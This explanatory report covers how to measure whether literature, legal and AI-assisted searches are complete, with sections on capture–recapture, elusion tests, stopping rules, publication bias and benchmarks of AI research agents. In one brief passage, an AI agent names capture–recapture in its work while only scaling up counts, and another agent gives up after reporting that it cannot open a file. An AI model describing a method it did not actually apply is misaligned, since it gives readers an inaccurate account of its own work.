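*A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* (Lagisz, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains how to test a search against studies already known to be relevant. Before writing the search, the review team gathers these studies from experts, earlier reviews and citation trails, but not from the databases it plans to search. It joins the studies' identification numbers with OR to make a query that returns only those studies, and drops any that the database does not hold. Combining this query with the real search using AND shows which known studies the search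 found. Using NOT to exclude the real search's results from the query shows which ones it missed, and their abstracts often contain words that the search should have included.

Suppose the ministry's team knows of 25 trials of school meals, and the database holds 22 of them. If the search finds 18, relative recall is 18/22, or 82%. With so few trials, the 95% interval runs from about 61% to 93%. Even a perfect score on a small set is weak evidence of high recall, since a search with 74% recall would find all of ten known studies about one time in twenty. The three trials missing from the database may also show where else to search.

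These intervals assume that the known studies are a random sample of the relevant ones, which is rarely true. People tend to know about often-cited studies, which are usually easy to find. If the known studies come from earlier reviews, the test can overstate recall because those reviews may have missed studies too, as *An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* points out. Lagisz and colleagues say there is currently no objective way to judge whether a set of known studies is representative.

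Teams can also spoil the test by adjusting the search until it passes. For *Existing evidence on the impact of changes in marine ecosystem structure*, the reviewers listed 30 important articles and refined their search terms until the search retrieved as many as practical. They found 29 across three sources and reported "96.7% comprehensiveness". Because they chose the terms partly for finding these articles, the figure probably overstates how well the search would find others. A team could avoid this by setting aside half of its known studies and testing the final search only on those.

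A low score is more informative, because a search that misses well-known studies has probably missed obscure ones too. The search for *What works in conservation* returned 33,852 records, which a reader might have taken as a sign of thoroughness, but the test showed that it had found only about 56% of the studies on the team's list. The reviewers reported this result and said they lacked the resources to improve the search.

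*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of AI research, combines a known-item test with a search outside its usual sources. In the known-item test, its search had a relative recall of 95% (interval 88% to 98%) against the reference lists of the two closest surveys. The team then ran four web searches of the ACL Anthology, an archive of language-technology papers that the main search did not cover directly. They concluded that papers published only there were "a real but modest blind spot", which the reference lists alone had not shown.

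Few reviewers report testing their searches. Lagisz and colleagues examined 100 systematic reviews from 2022 and 100 protocols (advance plans) for reviews by Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous medical reviews. Only one review and one protocol mentioned such a test, although 78 of the protocols involved an information specialist.

### Using the overlap between two searches

Capture–recapture comes from ecology. To estimate how many fish live in a lake, a biologist catches some, marks them, releases them and later makes a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch are marked, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

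Two literature searches can replace the two catches. If they find n₁ and n₂ studies, with m in common, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁n₂ / m.

Suppose one search finds 40 trials of school meals and another finds 30, with 24 in common. The first search found 24 of the second search's 30 trials, or 80%. If it found the same share of all trials, its 40 are 80% of the total, so there are 50 in all. Together the searches found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 trials, or 92% of the estimated total, and missed about four.

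In *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness* (Spoor, Airey and colleagues, 1996), the researchers recommend a correction for small samples, which in this notation is

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

It gives 49.8 trials here, almost the same estimate. Their variance formula puts the upper end of the 95% interval at about 55, so the 46 trials could be only 84% of the total even if the method's assumptions hold.

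Spoor and colleagues tested the method on one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*. They looked for randomised trials published over almost eleven years, once through the Medline database and once by going through the journal by hand. They estimated that there were 160 trials, two of which neither search had found, with an interval from zero to six for the number missed. The method suited this case because the two searches missed articles for different reasons. The hand searchers overlooked some through human error, while the Medline search missed some that were badly indexed or had abstracts that did not describe the study design.

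The formula for estimating the total number of studies from the overlap between two searches assumes that a study found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. Most pairs of searches don't meet this assumption because they tend to find the same studies. This makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too small.

For example, suppose there are 80 trials of school meals, but 30 of them are in languages or journals that neither search covers. Of the remaining 50, one search finds 80% and the other independently finds 60%. They return 40 and 30 trials with 24 in common, as before. The team still estimates that it has found 92% of the trials, but it has actually found only 46 of the 80, or 58%. Repeating both searches would not reveal the mistake.

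The opposite error occurs when the searches cover mostly different sources. If one covers medical journals and the other covers education journals, they might find 40 and 30 trials with only ten in common. The formula would then estimate a total of 120, which is probably too high.

Teams with more than two searches can use statistical models that allow for some dependence between the searches, but the estimate then varies with the choice of model. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes two medical reviews for which researchers compared a hand-picked model with one that software selected. For one review the estimates were 82 and 127 missing articles, and for the other they were 140 and 188.

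The result also depends on what the team counts. *The capture–mark–recapture technique can be used as a stopping rule* (Kastner, Straus and colleagues, 2009) applied the method to searches of four databases for trials of tools that help clinicians manage osteoporosis. The searches had found 1,246 of an estimated 1,838 articles that looked relevant from their titles and abstracts. After reading full texts, the reviewers had 42 of an estimated 49 relevant articles. A search can therefore miss many candidates but relatively few of the studies that belong in the review.

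A reader who sees a capture–recapture estimate should ask for the counts behind it. *Apodex Discovery* (2026) describes a task in which an AI agent had to estimate how many useful documents several sources held, with instructions to use capture–recapture. The agent named the method in its work but only scaled up from about thirty documents per source. For one source it reported 100 documents. A proper calculation used the Chao1 estimator, which adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number of distinct items seen, where f₁ is the number seen exactly once and f₂ the number seen exactly twice:

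391 + 336² / (2 × 51) ≈ 1,498.

Most of the 391 documents had appeared only once, a sign that many more remained unseen.

### Sampling the discarded documents

An elusion test estimates how many relevant documents a search or review discarded. Elusion is the share of discarded documents that are relevant. The tester reads a random sample of n discarded documents and counts the relevant ones. If there are none, elusion is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, by the rule of three. In the data room, if a sample of 300 documents contains no missed clause, up to about 117 clauses could still have been missed at that confidence level, and recall could be as low as 17%.

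A search can have a low elusion rate even if it misses most of the relevant documents. Six missed clauses among 11,976 discarded documents is an elusion rate of 0.05%. If the assistant had found nothing and discarded all 12,000 documents, the rate would still be only 0.25%. To calculate recall, the tester has to convert the rate into a number of missed documents and compare that with the number found.

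*Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives formulas for planning such a test. To rule out m or more missed items among N₀ discarded ones at 95% confidence, the tester needs to read about

N₀ × (1 − 0.05^(1/m))

documents without finding a relevant one. The table applies this to the report with 24 findings.

| Recall to guarantee | Most clauses the report can have missed | Documents to read, with no clause found |
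|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 1,350 |
| 80% | 6 | 4,170 |
| 90% | 2 | 7,560 |
| 95% | 1 | 9,300 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if the sample contains no missed clauses. The report's recall is 80%, but a sample of 4,170 documents would contain at least one of the six missed clauses 92% of the time, and the tester could then no longer guarantee 80%. A report has a good chance of passing the test only if its recall is well above the level the tester wants to guarantee.

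Better sampling cannot avoid most of this reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the average number of discarded documents a tester must read grows in proportion to N₀/m, even if the tester uses each result to choose the next document. Any test that passes a complete report 95% of the time and wrongly guarantees 80% recall no more than 5% of the time requires reading at least about 1,540 documents on average when the report is complete.

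The guarantee takes a lot of reading in the data room because relevant documents are rare. In a worked example from the same paper, software flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. A tester reads 300 of the discarded sentences and finds none relevant, so at most 853 relevant sentences are missing. The tester also reads 500 flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant, so the software has found at least 4,983. The guaranteed recall is 4,983/(4,983 + 853), or 85%. A sample of 300 discards supports a far stronger guarantee in this example than in the data room because several hundred omissions are a small share of the thousands of relevant sentences.

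Lawyers have sometimes greatly overestimated how much their searches found. They often sampled 2,399 documents, which is enough, according to *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021), to estimate elusion at 95% confidence with a margin of two percentage points. In the data room, that margin is about 240 documents, eight times the number of relevant clauses. If a sample of 2,399 contained no relevant documents, it would rule out more than 13 missed clauses, a much tighter limit than the margin suggests. Recall would then be at least 65%.

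The test also assumes that the tester recognises every relevant document. If they recognise only 80%, the limit of 117 missed clauses rises to about 150. A tester who shares the assistant's idea of what matters could pass over the same supplier contracts.

Repeating the test until it passes makes the result too optimistic. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) describes a common practice in which lawyers sample the discarded documents, resume searching if the sample contains relevant ones, then sample again. A lucky sample can end this process too early. If a test has a 5% chance of passing a bad review, ten independent attempts have a 40% chance of passing it at least once, assuming the review does not improve in between. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend finalizing the search before looking at the sample. If the team then uses what it finds in the sample to improve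 the search, it needs a fresh sample or a method designed for repeated testing.

### When to stop reading

A systematic review may begin with thousands of records, and reviewers traditionally read every title and abstract. Software can now rank the records by predicted relevance and update the ranking as reviewers include or exclude records. Most of the relevant studies then appear early, so reviewers could save a lot of work by stopping before the end, but they need a way to tell when few relevant studies remain.

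Some reviewers stop screening after a fixed number of irrelevant records in a row. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, tested this rule 100 times on each of 21 datasets whose relevant records were already known. Stopping after 50 irrelevant records in a row saved 41% of the work on average but missed the target of 95% recall in 39% of cases. In the worst 5% of runs, recall was 53% or lower, according to *Computer-assisted screening in systematic evidence synthesis requires robust and well-evaluated stopping criteria* (Callaghan, Müller-Hansen and colleagues, 2024).

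A reviewer can also estimate the total number of relevant studies from a random sample before starting. *When to stop reviewing* gives the example of a reviewer who finds five relevant studies in a sample of 100, infers that there are 500 among 10,000, and stops after finding that many. But five in 100 is consistent with anything from about 160 to 1,130 relevant studies. If the estimate is too low, the reviewer stops early, and if it is too high, they read everything. In Callaghan and Müller-Hansen's tests, this approach missed the recall target about 40% of the time.

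Callaghan and Müller-Hansen proposed a statistical rule instead. The reviewers choose a target recall, such as 95%, and a confidence level. After reading the highest-ranked records, they start drawing from the remaining ones at random. At each step they calculate the smallest number of relevant records that must have remained when the random sampling began if they have not yet reached the target:

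K = ⌊ρ_seen / τ − ρ_ranked + 1⌋.

Here τ is the target recall, ρ_seen is the number of relevant records found so far, ρ_ranked is the number found before random sampling began, and the brackets mean rounding down. The reviewers then calculate the chance of finding as few relevant records as they did if K relevant records had remained. They stop when this chance falls below 5%.

As in the data room, reviewers have to check more records to show that they have reached their target when relevant records are rare. For example, one dataset had 5,999 records, of which 47 were relevant. The reviewers reached the target when they had found 45, but they could not know this, and 5,029 records remained. To stop, they had to rule out three or more relevant records among those 5,029. By the elusion test formula, they would have to check about 3,180 more records and find no relevant ones. In a dataset with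 240 relevant records, reviewers at the same stage had to rule out 13 or more among the remaining 3,369, which would take only about 690 checks.

With this rule, the simulated reviews missed the target in 3.3% of cases and saved 15% of the work on average. A variant that treats the most recently read records as a random sample missed the target in about 1% of cases and saved 17%. The variant depends on the ranking being at least as good as chance, because records near the top should then contain at least as many relevant studies as those still unread. Callaghan and Müller-Hansen did not formally correct for checking the rule repeatedly, but the results of these tests suggest that this did little harm.

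*Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 reviews in which software excluded records that nobody had read. Of these, 57 did not state the rule used to decide when to stop screening, and only seven discussed the possible biases or limitations. Callaghan and colleagues recommend that reviewers report a target recall and how confident they are that they reached it, even if they stopped because they ran out of time or money.

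Researchers have recently questioned whether high recall is always necessary. *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) criticises existing rules because they don't account for how the evidence will be used, and proposes weighing the cost of further reading against its value for a decision. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, test a related idea on reviews of medical tests. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a test detects at least 75% of cases. Under their "confidence boundary" rule, software updates its estimate of that percentage after each relevant study, and the review stops when the whole 95% confidence interval is on one side of 75%.

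The rule was tried on 135 questions from published reviews. For questions about how many cases a test detects, it stopped after finding 42% of the relevant studies on average, reached the same answer as the full evidence 92.6% of the time, and saved 74% of the reading. For questions about false alarms, it stopped after finding 31% of the relevant studies on average, reached the same answer 97% of the time, and saved 85% of the reading.

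An older rule, the "knee" rule, did about as well as the confidence rule on the questions about detection. It stops the reading when new relevant studies become much less frequent. One version saved 75% of the reading, found 91% of the relevant studies and agreed with the full evidence 98% of the time. The confidence rule's main advantage was that it more often kept going when the available evidence could not settle the question. Fletcher and Stevenson warn that their methods may work poorly when there are few studies.

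A rule that stops a search after finding 42% of the relevant documents can suit a yes-or-no question about an average, where one more study rarely changes the answer, but it would not suit someone buying a company, because a single unread contract could stop the deal.

Elusion tests and stopping rules measure recall only within the pool of records that the original search returned. In the World Bank's test, searching by catalogue label found 45% of the relevant trials. If reviewers screened those results with 95% recall, they would finish with about 43% of the relevant trials. Even within the pool, a recall figure depends on which records the team counts as relevant. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, all four workflows rejected two records that deserved a full reading. Those records did not change the reported recall because the team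 had already fixed which studies to count.

### Trials that nobody published

A search of published work cannot find unpublished studies. Publication bias occurs when researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results, so the published studies make a treatment look better than it is. Measuring this bias requires a list of studies that does not depend on whether they were published.

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the published literature with the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) records of antidepressant trials. Drug companies must register with the FDA every trial they intend to use to support an application to sell a drug, and must report the results using the methods they specified in advance. From the FDA's reviews, Turner and colleagues identified 74 trials of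 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. They then searched databases and reference lists for matching articles and contacted the manufacturers.

| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Someone who found every published article would have 51 of the 74 trials, or 69%. In those articles, 48 of the 51 trials (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA considered only 38 of the 74 (51%) positive. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's data, so the published figure was 32% higher. Part of this difference comes from the 11 trials that journals presented as positive but the FDA did not consider positive, so a reader could have found the articles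 on those trials and still got the wrong result.

Turner and colleagues looked for articles about individual trials and excluded those that covered several at once. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* reports that 32 of the 74 trials had no article of their own, but 23 of those appeared in articles that pooled several trials. The other nine were entirely unpublished. The pooled articles gave individual results on the original question, whether the drug worked better than placebo, for only 22% of the trials that had appeared nowhere else.

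Capture–recapture would not have revealed the nine trials that nobody published in any form, because two literature searches would both have missed them, leaving their overlap unchanged.

Reviewers often look for publication bias with a funnel plot, which shows each trial's estimated effect against its standard error, a measure of uncertainty. Small trials have larger standard errors, so their results spread more widely, and the points should form a roughly symmetrical funnel. If small trials with poor results are missing, one side of the funnel will have a gap.

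*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* (Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud, 2012) includes funnel plots of the published trials, which show no visible asymmetry for any of the 12 drugs, although 23 of the 74 trials were unpublished. This may be partly because each drug had only about four published trials, too few to form a clear shape. The unpublished trials were also about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153, so their absence would not leave a gap among the small trials in particular. Asymmetry also does not prove bias, because it can have other causes.

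Trinquart and colleagues also tried two statistical corrections and compared them with the FDA's data. A regression model lowered the estimated benefit of fluoxetine (Prozac) from 0.27 to almost zero, although the FDA figure was 0.26 and every fluoxetine trial had been published. A model of which trials get published did better overall. It lowered the estimate for paroxetine from 0.59 to 0.44, close to the FDA's 0.43, but left the estimate for sertraline at 0.36, compared with the FDA's 0.25. Without the FDA's data, a reader could not have known which corrections to trust.

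Reporting has improved since. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals reported 47% of the negative trials in line with the FDA's verdict, up from 11%, and the published results exaggerated the average benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10. Journals reported all 15 positive trials accurately, so a literature search would still find positive results more reliably than negative ones.

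The FDA's records can expose these gaps because companies register trials before knowing the results. But companies have to register only the trials they intend to use in a US application. A ministry reviewing school meals would need a similar register for education research, which would not reveal a trial that nobody had entered.

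## How completely AI research assistants search

The FDA's records provided an independent list of antidepressant trials, which made it possible to count how many were missing from the journals. Researchers test AI research assistants in a similar way, by choosing questions for which someone has already compiled the answer and measuring how much of it the assistant finds. In tests published in 2026, the best scores ranged from about 25% to about 95%. Scores were highest when the question defined exactly what belonged on the list.

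### Questions with a complete answer key

*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) contains 900 questions designed to test whether an agent can compile a complete list, though some have a single answer. One question asks for every country with one to two million people, a life expectancy of at least 75 and a measles immunization rate of at least 85%, using World Bank data for 2023. Questions refer to fixed dates or sources so the answers should not change. To check the answer key, three reviewers researched the answers without seeing it. The team then resolved disagreements and dropped ambiguous questions.

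Each answer gets an F1 score, which combines its precision with its recall against the reference list:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The benchmark's main score is the average F1 over all questions. A stricter measure counts an answer as "fully correct" only if it contains every item on the reference list and nothing else. A language model decides whether two differently worded items match.

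In the paper's results, published in January 2026, Google's Gemini Deep Research Agent had the best average F1, 81.9%, but only 66.1% of its answers were fully correct. Another 10.3% included everything on the reference list plus at least one wrong item, and 10.0% contained no correct items. The remaining 14% or so were partly right, so roughly 24% of its answers lacked at least one item on the list.

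Gupta and colleagues found that some agents stop searching too early, while others continue too long and add doubtful items to their lists. In one example of stopping early, GPT-5 Pro was asked about punctuality at US airports. It found a spreadsheet that was supposed to contain all the data, reported that it could not open the file, and stopped. The Gemini agent came across the same data, kept searching elsewhere and got part of the answer. An agent has to decide when to stop without knowing how long the list should be, a problem that stopping rules address in systematic reviews.

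### An average of 94% and 77% complete answers

Scores rose quickly. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz lists Anthropic's DeepSearchQA results as 94.2% for Claude Mythos 5 and 94.4% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview. LLM Reference's *DeepSearchQA* page, which collects published scores, lists an F1 of 95.0% for Kimi K3. Its developer, Moonshot, reported that score in July 2026 but did not disclose how it ran the test.

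In August, however, the best result in OpenRouter's *DeepSearchQA* (2026) was 77.0%, from Claude Opus 5, which got 574 of the 745 questions in its run right. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, used the same questions but counted only answers that included every expected item and no unsupported extras.

A high average F1 can coexist with many incomplete answers. Suppose a test has 100 questions, each with a ten-item answer. An agent gets 77 of them exactly right. On 18 it reports eight of the ten items and nothing wrong, which gives a precision of 1, a recall of 0.8 and an F1 of 0.89. On the last five it finds nothing. Its average is

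(77 × 1 + 18 × 0.89 + 5 × 0) / 100 = 0.93.

The average is 93%, but 23 answers are incomplete. An agent that left one item out of every list would average 95% without giving any complete answers.

In practice, incomplete answers may lack more than one or two items. In the January results, the Gemini agent's answers that were neither fully correct nor entirely wrong must have averaged an F1 of about 66% to produce its overall score. An answer with no wrong entries gets 66% if it includes only about half of the list. In one of OpenRouter's examples, the question asked which universities appeared in three rankings, and the correct answer was five American universities. The agent named Harvard and Yale, stated 55% confidence, and missed the other three because it never ran a separate search for one of the rankings. Its answer would have an F1 of 57%, but OpenRouter gave it zero.

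Strict grading is only one reason for the gap between 94% and 77%, because the tests also used different models and tools. According to the system card for Claude Opus 5, the technical report published with the model, Anthropic lets its models search, open whole web pages and use tools from within code when it runs DeepSearchQA. The models can use up to about a million tokens per question, and Anthropic reports the average F1. OpenRouter's models received only excerpts from search results and could not open pages or run code. OpenRouter warns that this makes its absolute scores lower than those of full research agents. Its 171 failures also include any complete lists that also contained a wrong item, so more than 77% of the lists may have had no omissions.

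The number of searches made a large difference. With the search provider that gave the best result, Claude Opus 5 completed 34.8% of answers when limited to one search turn, 58.0% with five and 77.0% with 25, while the average cost per question rose from $0.12 to $3.32. GPT-5.6 Luna, a much cheaper model, completed 73 of 100 answers with 25 turns and another provider, at $0.10 a question. A buyer comparing assistants should therefore ask how many searches each one may run. The questions are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of the answers, which would inflate their scores.

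### Reports without a fixed list

Most research requests are less precise than "every country with a measles immunization rate of at least 85%". In *DRBench Pro*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested reports on broader topics, so they had to decide what a good report might contain. They started from 48 Wikipedia articles and followed links up to three steps away, using a language model to choose which links to keep. This produced a tree for each article, in which every link represents a relationship between two subjects. They then defined 144 research tasks, selecting ten main branches for each.

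The same model wrote a question for each task without listing the hidden subjects, so the agent had to work out what to cover. A judge model then checked the report for each relationship in the tree, about 300 per task, and gave no credit for partial coverage.

Each report is scored on breadth and depth. Breadth is highest when a report covers all ten branches, and each branch counts equally. A report earns depth credit for following a chain of related facts, but later facts earn less if an earlier link is missing. The overall score for a task is the geometric mean, √(breadth × depth), so doing badly on either lowers it.

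Claude Opus 5 had the best overall score of the 16 agents, 57.0%, with 53.1% for breadth and 61.9% for depth. Grok 4.5 was next at 51.0%, and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research scored 49.4%. These scores are weighted, so they aren't the exact shares of the facts that the reports included. Claude Opus 5 also didn't necessarily leave out 43% of what readers needed, because the question doesn't ask for 300 specific relationships and a concise report could reasonably omit many of them.

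The benchmark's rankings are more informative than its absolute scores. Three experts rated 72 of the reports for overall quality, and their rankings agreed well with the benchmark's, with an average within-task correlation of 0.83. Averaged over all 16 agents, coverage was 54% for software development but only 29% for industrial topics, so an assistant that writes thorough reports on software may be less thorough for someone buying a manufacturing company.

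Such scores can also depend on which model grades the reports. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 includes DRACO, a test that grades research reports on breadth and depth as well as accuracy. According to the card, changing the grading model can shift scores by 10 to 25 points, although the systems stay in the same order.

Omissions are easier to define in reports on disputed questions, which should include arguments on both sides. A checker can look for a missing side without a list of facts. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, asked AI search products 168 debate questions and called an answer one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for the position in the question and one against it. In August 2025, the deep-research modes of five products gave one-sided answers between 54.7% (GPT-5) and 94.8% (Microsoft's Copilot) of the time. A separate You.com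 research product, which used about 200 sources per answer, gave no one-sided answers.

One sentence from the other side is enough to pass, so an answer can pass and still omit most of the opposing evidence. But the questions invited one-sided answers. One asked, "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Someone who asks that has requested only one side, although a careful adviser would mention the other. The products have changed since the test, but users can easily repeat the question with a current product. They can ask for the case for and the case against in separate requests and compare the evidence in the two answers.

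### Comparing the search with what experts chose

The lowest scores come from comparisons with published academic surveys. *TaxoBench* used 72 highly cited surveys of research on language models, which sorted 3,815 papers into categories, an average of 53 per survey. Seven research agents received only the topic of each survey. The best, o3, found 20.9% of the papers, or about 11 per survey, and the worst found 3.2%. In a later test of three newer agents, the best found 25.1%.

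In 119 of the 504 runs, the agent found the survey whose papers formed the answer key, so it could in principle have followed the references. A recall of 21% measures agreement with one team's selection of papers, and other experts might have chosen differently. About 70% of the papers that o3 listed were not among the experts' choices. Some were probably irrelevant, and others may have been good papers that the experts had left out.

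Systematic reviews provide a better comparison because they follow written rules for which studies to include. In the World Bank's test on 29 systematic reviews, searching by catalogue label found 45% of the known trials, while searching by meaning found 85%. The catalogue's categories explain part of the difference. When a user asked what helps households recover after natural disasters, the catalogue had entries for drought and climate change but none for natural disasters. The system could ignore that part of the question or treat it as a question about drought, and miss studies of floods and earthquakes.

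To search by meaning, the World Bank's software converts every trial result into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that results about similar things have similar embeddings. It converts the question in the same way and retrieves the closest results, and a language model then reads each one and discards those that are irrelevant. Reading 1,000 results found about 83% of the known trials. Reading another 1,500 raised this to only 85%, so going further down the same ranking would probably not find many of the rest. Adding the catalogue search, which finds trials by a different route, raised the total to 88%. The deeper search took a median of 77 seconds, compared with six for the catalogue, but its recall was nearly twice as high, which justifies the extra time.

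The World Bank's test covered only the 7,354 trials in its database at the time. Research assistants that search the wider literature have usually done worse. *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Systematic Reviews* tested Elicit, a commercial research assistant, on four published reviews. Its sensitivity (recall) averaged 37.9%, ranging from 25.5% to 69.2%, while the reviews' own searches averaged 93.5%. A larger share of Elicit's results were relevant (39.6% precision against 7.6%), so a reader judging by relevance alone would have preferred Elicit even though it missed most of the studies.

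The comparison favours the original searches because they produced most of the list against which both were scored. The list includes a study they missed only if the reviewers found it another way, such as by following references. Elicit also found some of these studies. The study concludes that Elicit could not replace a conventional search at that time but was a useful addition.

Elicit's own tests are more favourable. *Evaluating Elicit's Paper Search* reports that Elicit's first 50 results included, on average, 60.3% of the papers that experts had used to answer biomedical questions, and so missed about two in five. The next-best of the six systems tested found 47.4%. These results don't contradict the independent study, because Elicit tested a newer search service on narrower questions.

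Results for other tools vary widely. Slides from an evidence review on the National Academies' website summarise 18 studies of 22 automated search tools, published up to October 2025. Compared with search strategies written by people, the tools had a median recall of 17%, with a range of 0% to 97%. Because the range is so wide, the median is a poor guide to any one product's recall, and a team that plans to rely on a tool needs to test it on studies the team already knows about.

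### Why screening results look better

Automated systems have done much better at screening the records that a search returns. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) summarises several tests. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo screened 22,666 papers and kept 97.1% of the relevant ones, but it correctly rejected only 37.7% of the others. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 records were relevant, the model would lose about three of them and leave people to read about 6,170 irrelevant ones.

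A more recent model, small enough to run on a researcher's own computer, scored an F1 of 98.9% on one review, almost reproducing the reviewers' decisions, and 76.0% and 83.6% on two others. The same summary describes a comparison in which language models screened far better than Rayyan, a widely used screening tool based on older methods.

High agreement with human reviewers can be misleading when nearly all the records are irrelevant. If 99% of the records should be rejected, software that rejects everything agrees with a perfect reviewer 99% of the time but finds none of the relevant records, a recall of zero.

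If a model can screen tens of thousands of records, a team can also search much more broadly and rely less on guessing the right keywords. *Automating literature screening and knowledge synthesis with large language models* (2026) reports that this kind of screening found papers with usable data that would have been hard to find with conventional search strategies. The World Bank likewise combines a wide search with a model that reads every result.

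The search still limits which papers a review can include. In two reviews, *ReviewPilot* took at most 1,000 results from each of three databases, so screening could not recover a relevant paper that ranked below the top 1,000 in all three. Although the screening had appeared to work well, a researcher who examined the exclusions reinstated four records in the biomedical review and three in the other, including an evaluation of an interactive tool.

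### Papers the agent saw but never opened

A recall figure shows how much an assistant missed but not why. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, recorded every search result an agent saw and every paper it tried to read. Each of their 540 questions described one scientific paper that the agent had to identify. In one version of the test, they instructed the agent to use the whole question as its search query. In another, the agent wrote short keyword queries and could revise them.

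| Outcome | Whole question as query | Short keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 96 | 133 |
| Wrong, and the paper never appeared in the results | 333 | 64 |
| Wrong, and the paper appeared but the agent never opened it | 67 | 277 |
| Wrong, although the agent tried to read the paper | 44 | 66 |

Better queries brought the right paper into the results for 476 questions instead of 207, but the agent gave only 37 more correct answers. Most of the failures had shifted from finding the paper to recognizing it in the results. With keywords, the agent overlooked the paper 277 times after it appeared in a list of results. The paper first appeared among the top five results in 175 cases, and the agent never opened it in 83 of those.

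To make the agent read more, Li and Zhao required it to look inside a paper from its latest results before it could search again or answer. The agent made 27% more attempts to read papers but reached the right paper on only 199 questions, up from 191. Most of the extra reading went to the wrong papers because search results could contain up to 200. The number of correct answers stayed at 133, as the agent got 60 new questions right and 60 others wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Many runs also ended because the agent reached a limit on its turns or on the amount of text it could handle, including 167 of the 277 in which it had overlooked the right paper.

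Li and Zhao had put the full text of all the target papers into the collection, which made them easier to find. On the open web, a larger share might never appear in the search results. The test also required only one paper per question, while an agent compiling a full list would have to open many. Still, it helps someone checking a report to know whether a missing document never appeared in the results or appeared and was passed over. If the log lists a relevant contract among the results but the assistant never opened it, rewording the query won't help. A second reader, or a second model, should go through the unopened results, which are far fewer than the remaining documents in the data room.

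### When the reference list has gaps

All these recall figures depend on a list that someone compiled by searching, and that search may have missed things too. Suppose the reference list contains a share c of everything that belongs. If a tool finds a share a of the listed items and a share b of the unlisted ones, then

true recall = c × a + (1 − c) × b.

Measured recall covers only the relevant trials that the reviewers found, so it is correct only if the tool is equally good at finding the ones they missed. If the 29 reviews behind the World Bank's 88% had found only 80% of the relevant trials in the database, and the tool found half of the others, its true recall would be 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.5, or about 80%. Trials that experienced reviewers overlooked may well be hard for software to find too, for instance because their abstracts are vague, and that would make the published figure too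 high. But a tool that searches differently from the reviewers could find a larger share of the trials they missed than of the ones they found, and then the published figure would be too low.

Gaps in the answer key also lower the scores of accurate agents. If a complete answer has ten items and the key lists only eight, an agent that reports all ten gets a precision of 80%. DeepSearchQA would count its answer as padded, and OpenRouter would fail it. This mattered little when the best agent got a third of the answers wrong. Now that average scores are around 95%, mistakes in the key could account for a larger share of the remaining failures. Gupta and colleagues note that the key may also go out of date when a website changes or disappears.

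Using a language model to compile the list creates further uncertainty. For *How we evaluated Elicit Systematic Review*, Elicit used a model to identify which papers 58 published reviews had included, so its tool was not penalized for missing a paper that the model had also overlooked. To test how much the choice of model matters, Huang and colleagues had Kimi K2.6 build new reference trees for ten tasks whose original trees came from another company's model, Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5 scored 56.8% with the original trees and 40.2% with the new ones. The other three agents also lost between 12 and 18 points, and the ranking of the four did not change. Measured coverage therefore depended heavily on which model had decided what the reports should contain.

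Researchers can find some of the gaps in a reference list by having people check every item that a tool reported but the list lacks. Each of these items is either a mistake by the tool or an omission from the list.

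## Due diligence, auditing and legal disclosure

Auditors, trial lawyers and people who buy companies also rely on records that they cannot read in full. Auditors have the clearest method for finding what those records leave out. They follow the *Auditing Standards* of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which apply to audits of US public companies. Under these rules, a company that publishes accounts makes several assertions about them, including two that need separate tests. "Existence or occurrence" means that the assets and debts in the accounts are real and that the transactions took place. "Completeness" means that the accounts include everything they should.

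### From the ledger to the warehouse, and back

Auditors use vouching to test whether recorded sales took place. If a wholesaler's sales ledger has 2,280 entries for the year, an auditor might draw 60 and look for the invoice, customer's order and shipping note behind each one. If a manager invented one of those sales to meet a target, the auditor will find no genuine shipping note. Because vouching starts from entries in the ledger, it cannot find sales that were left out, just as a citation check cannot find what a summary omits.

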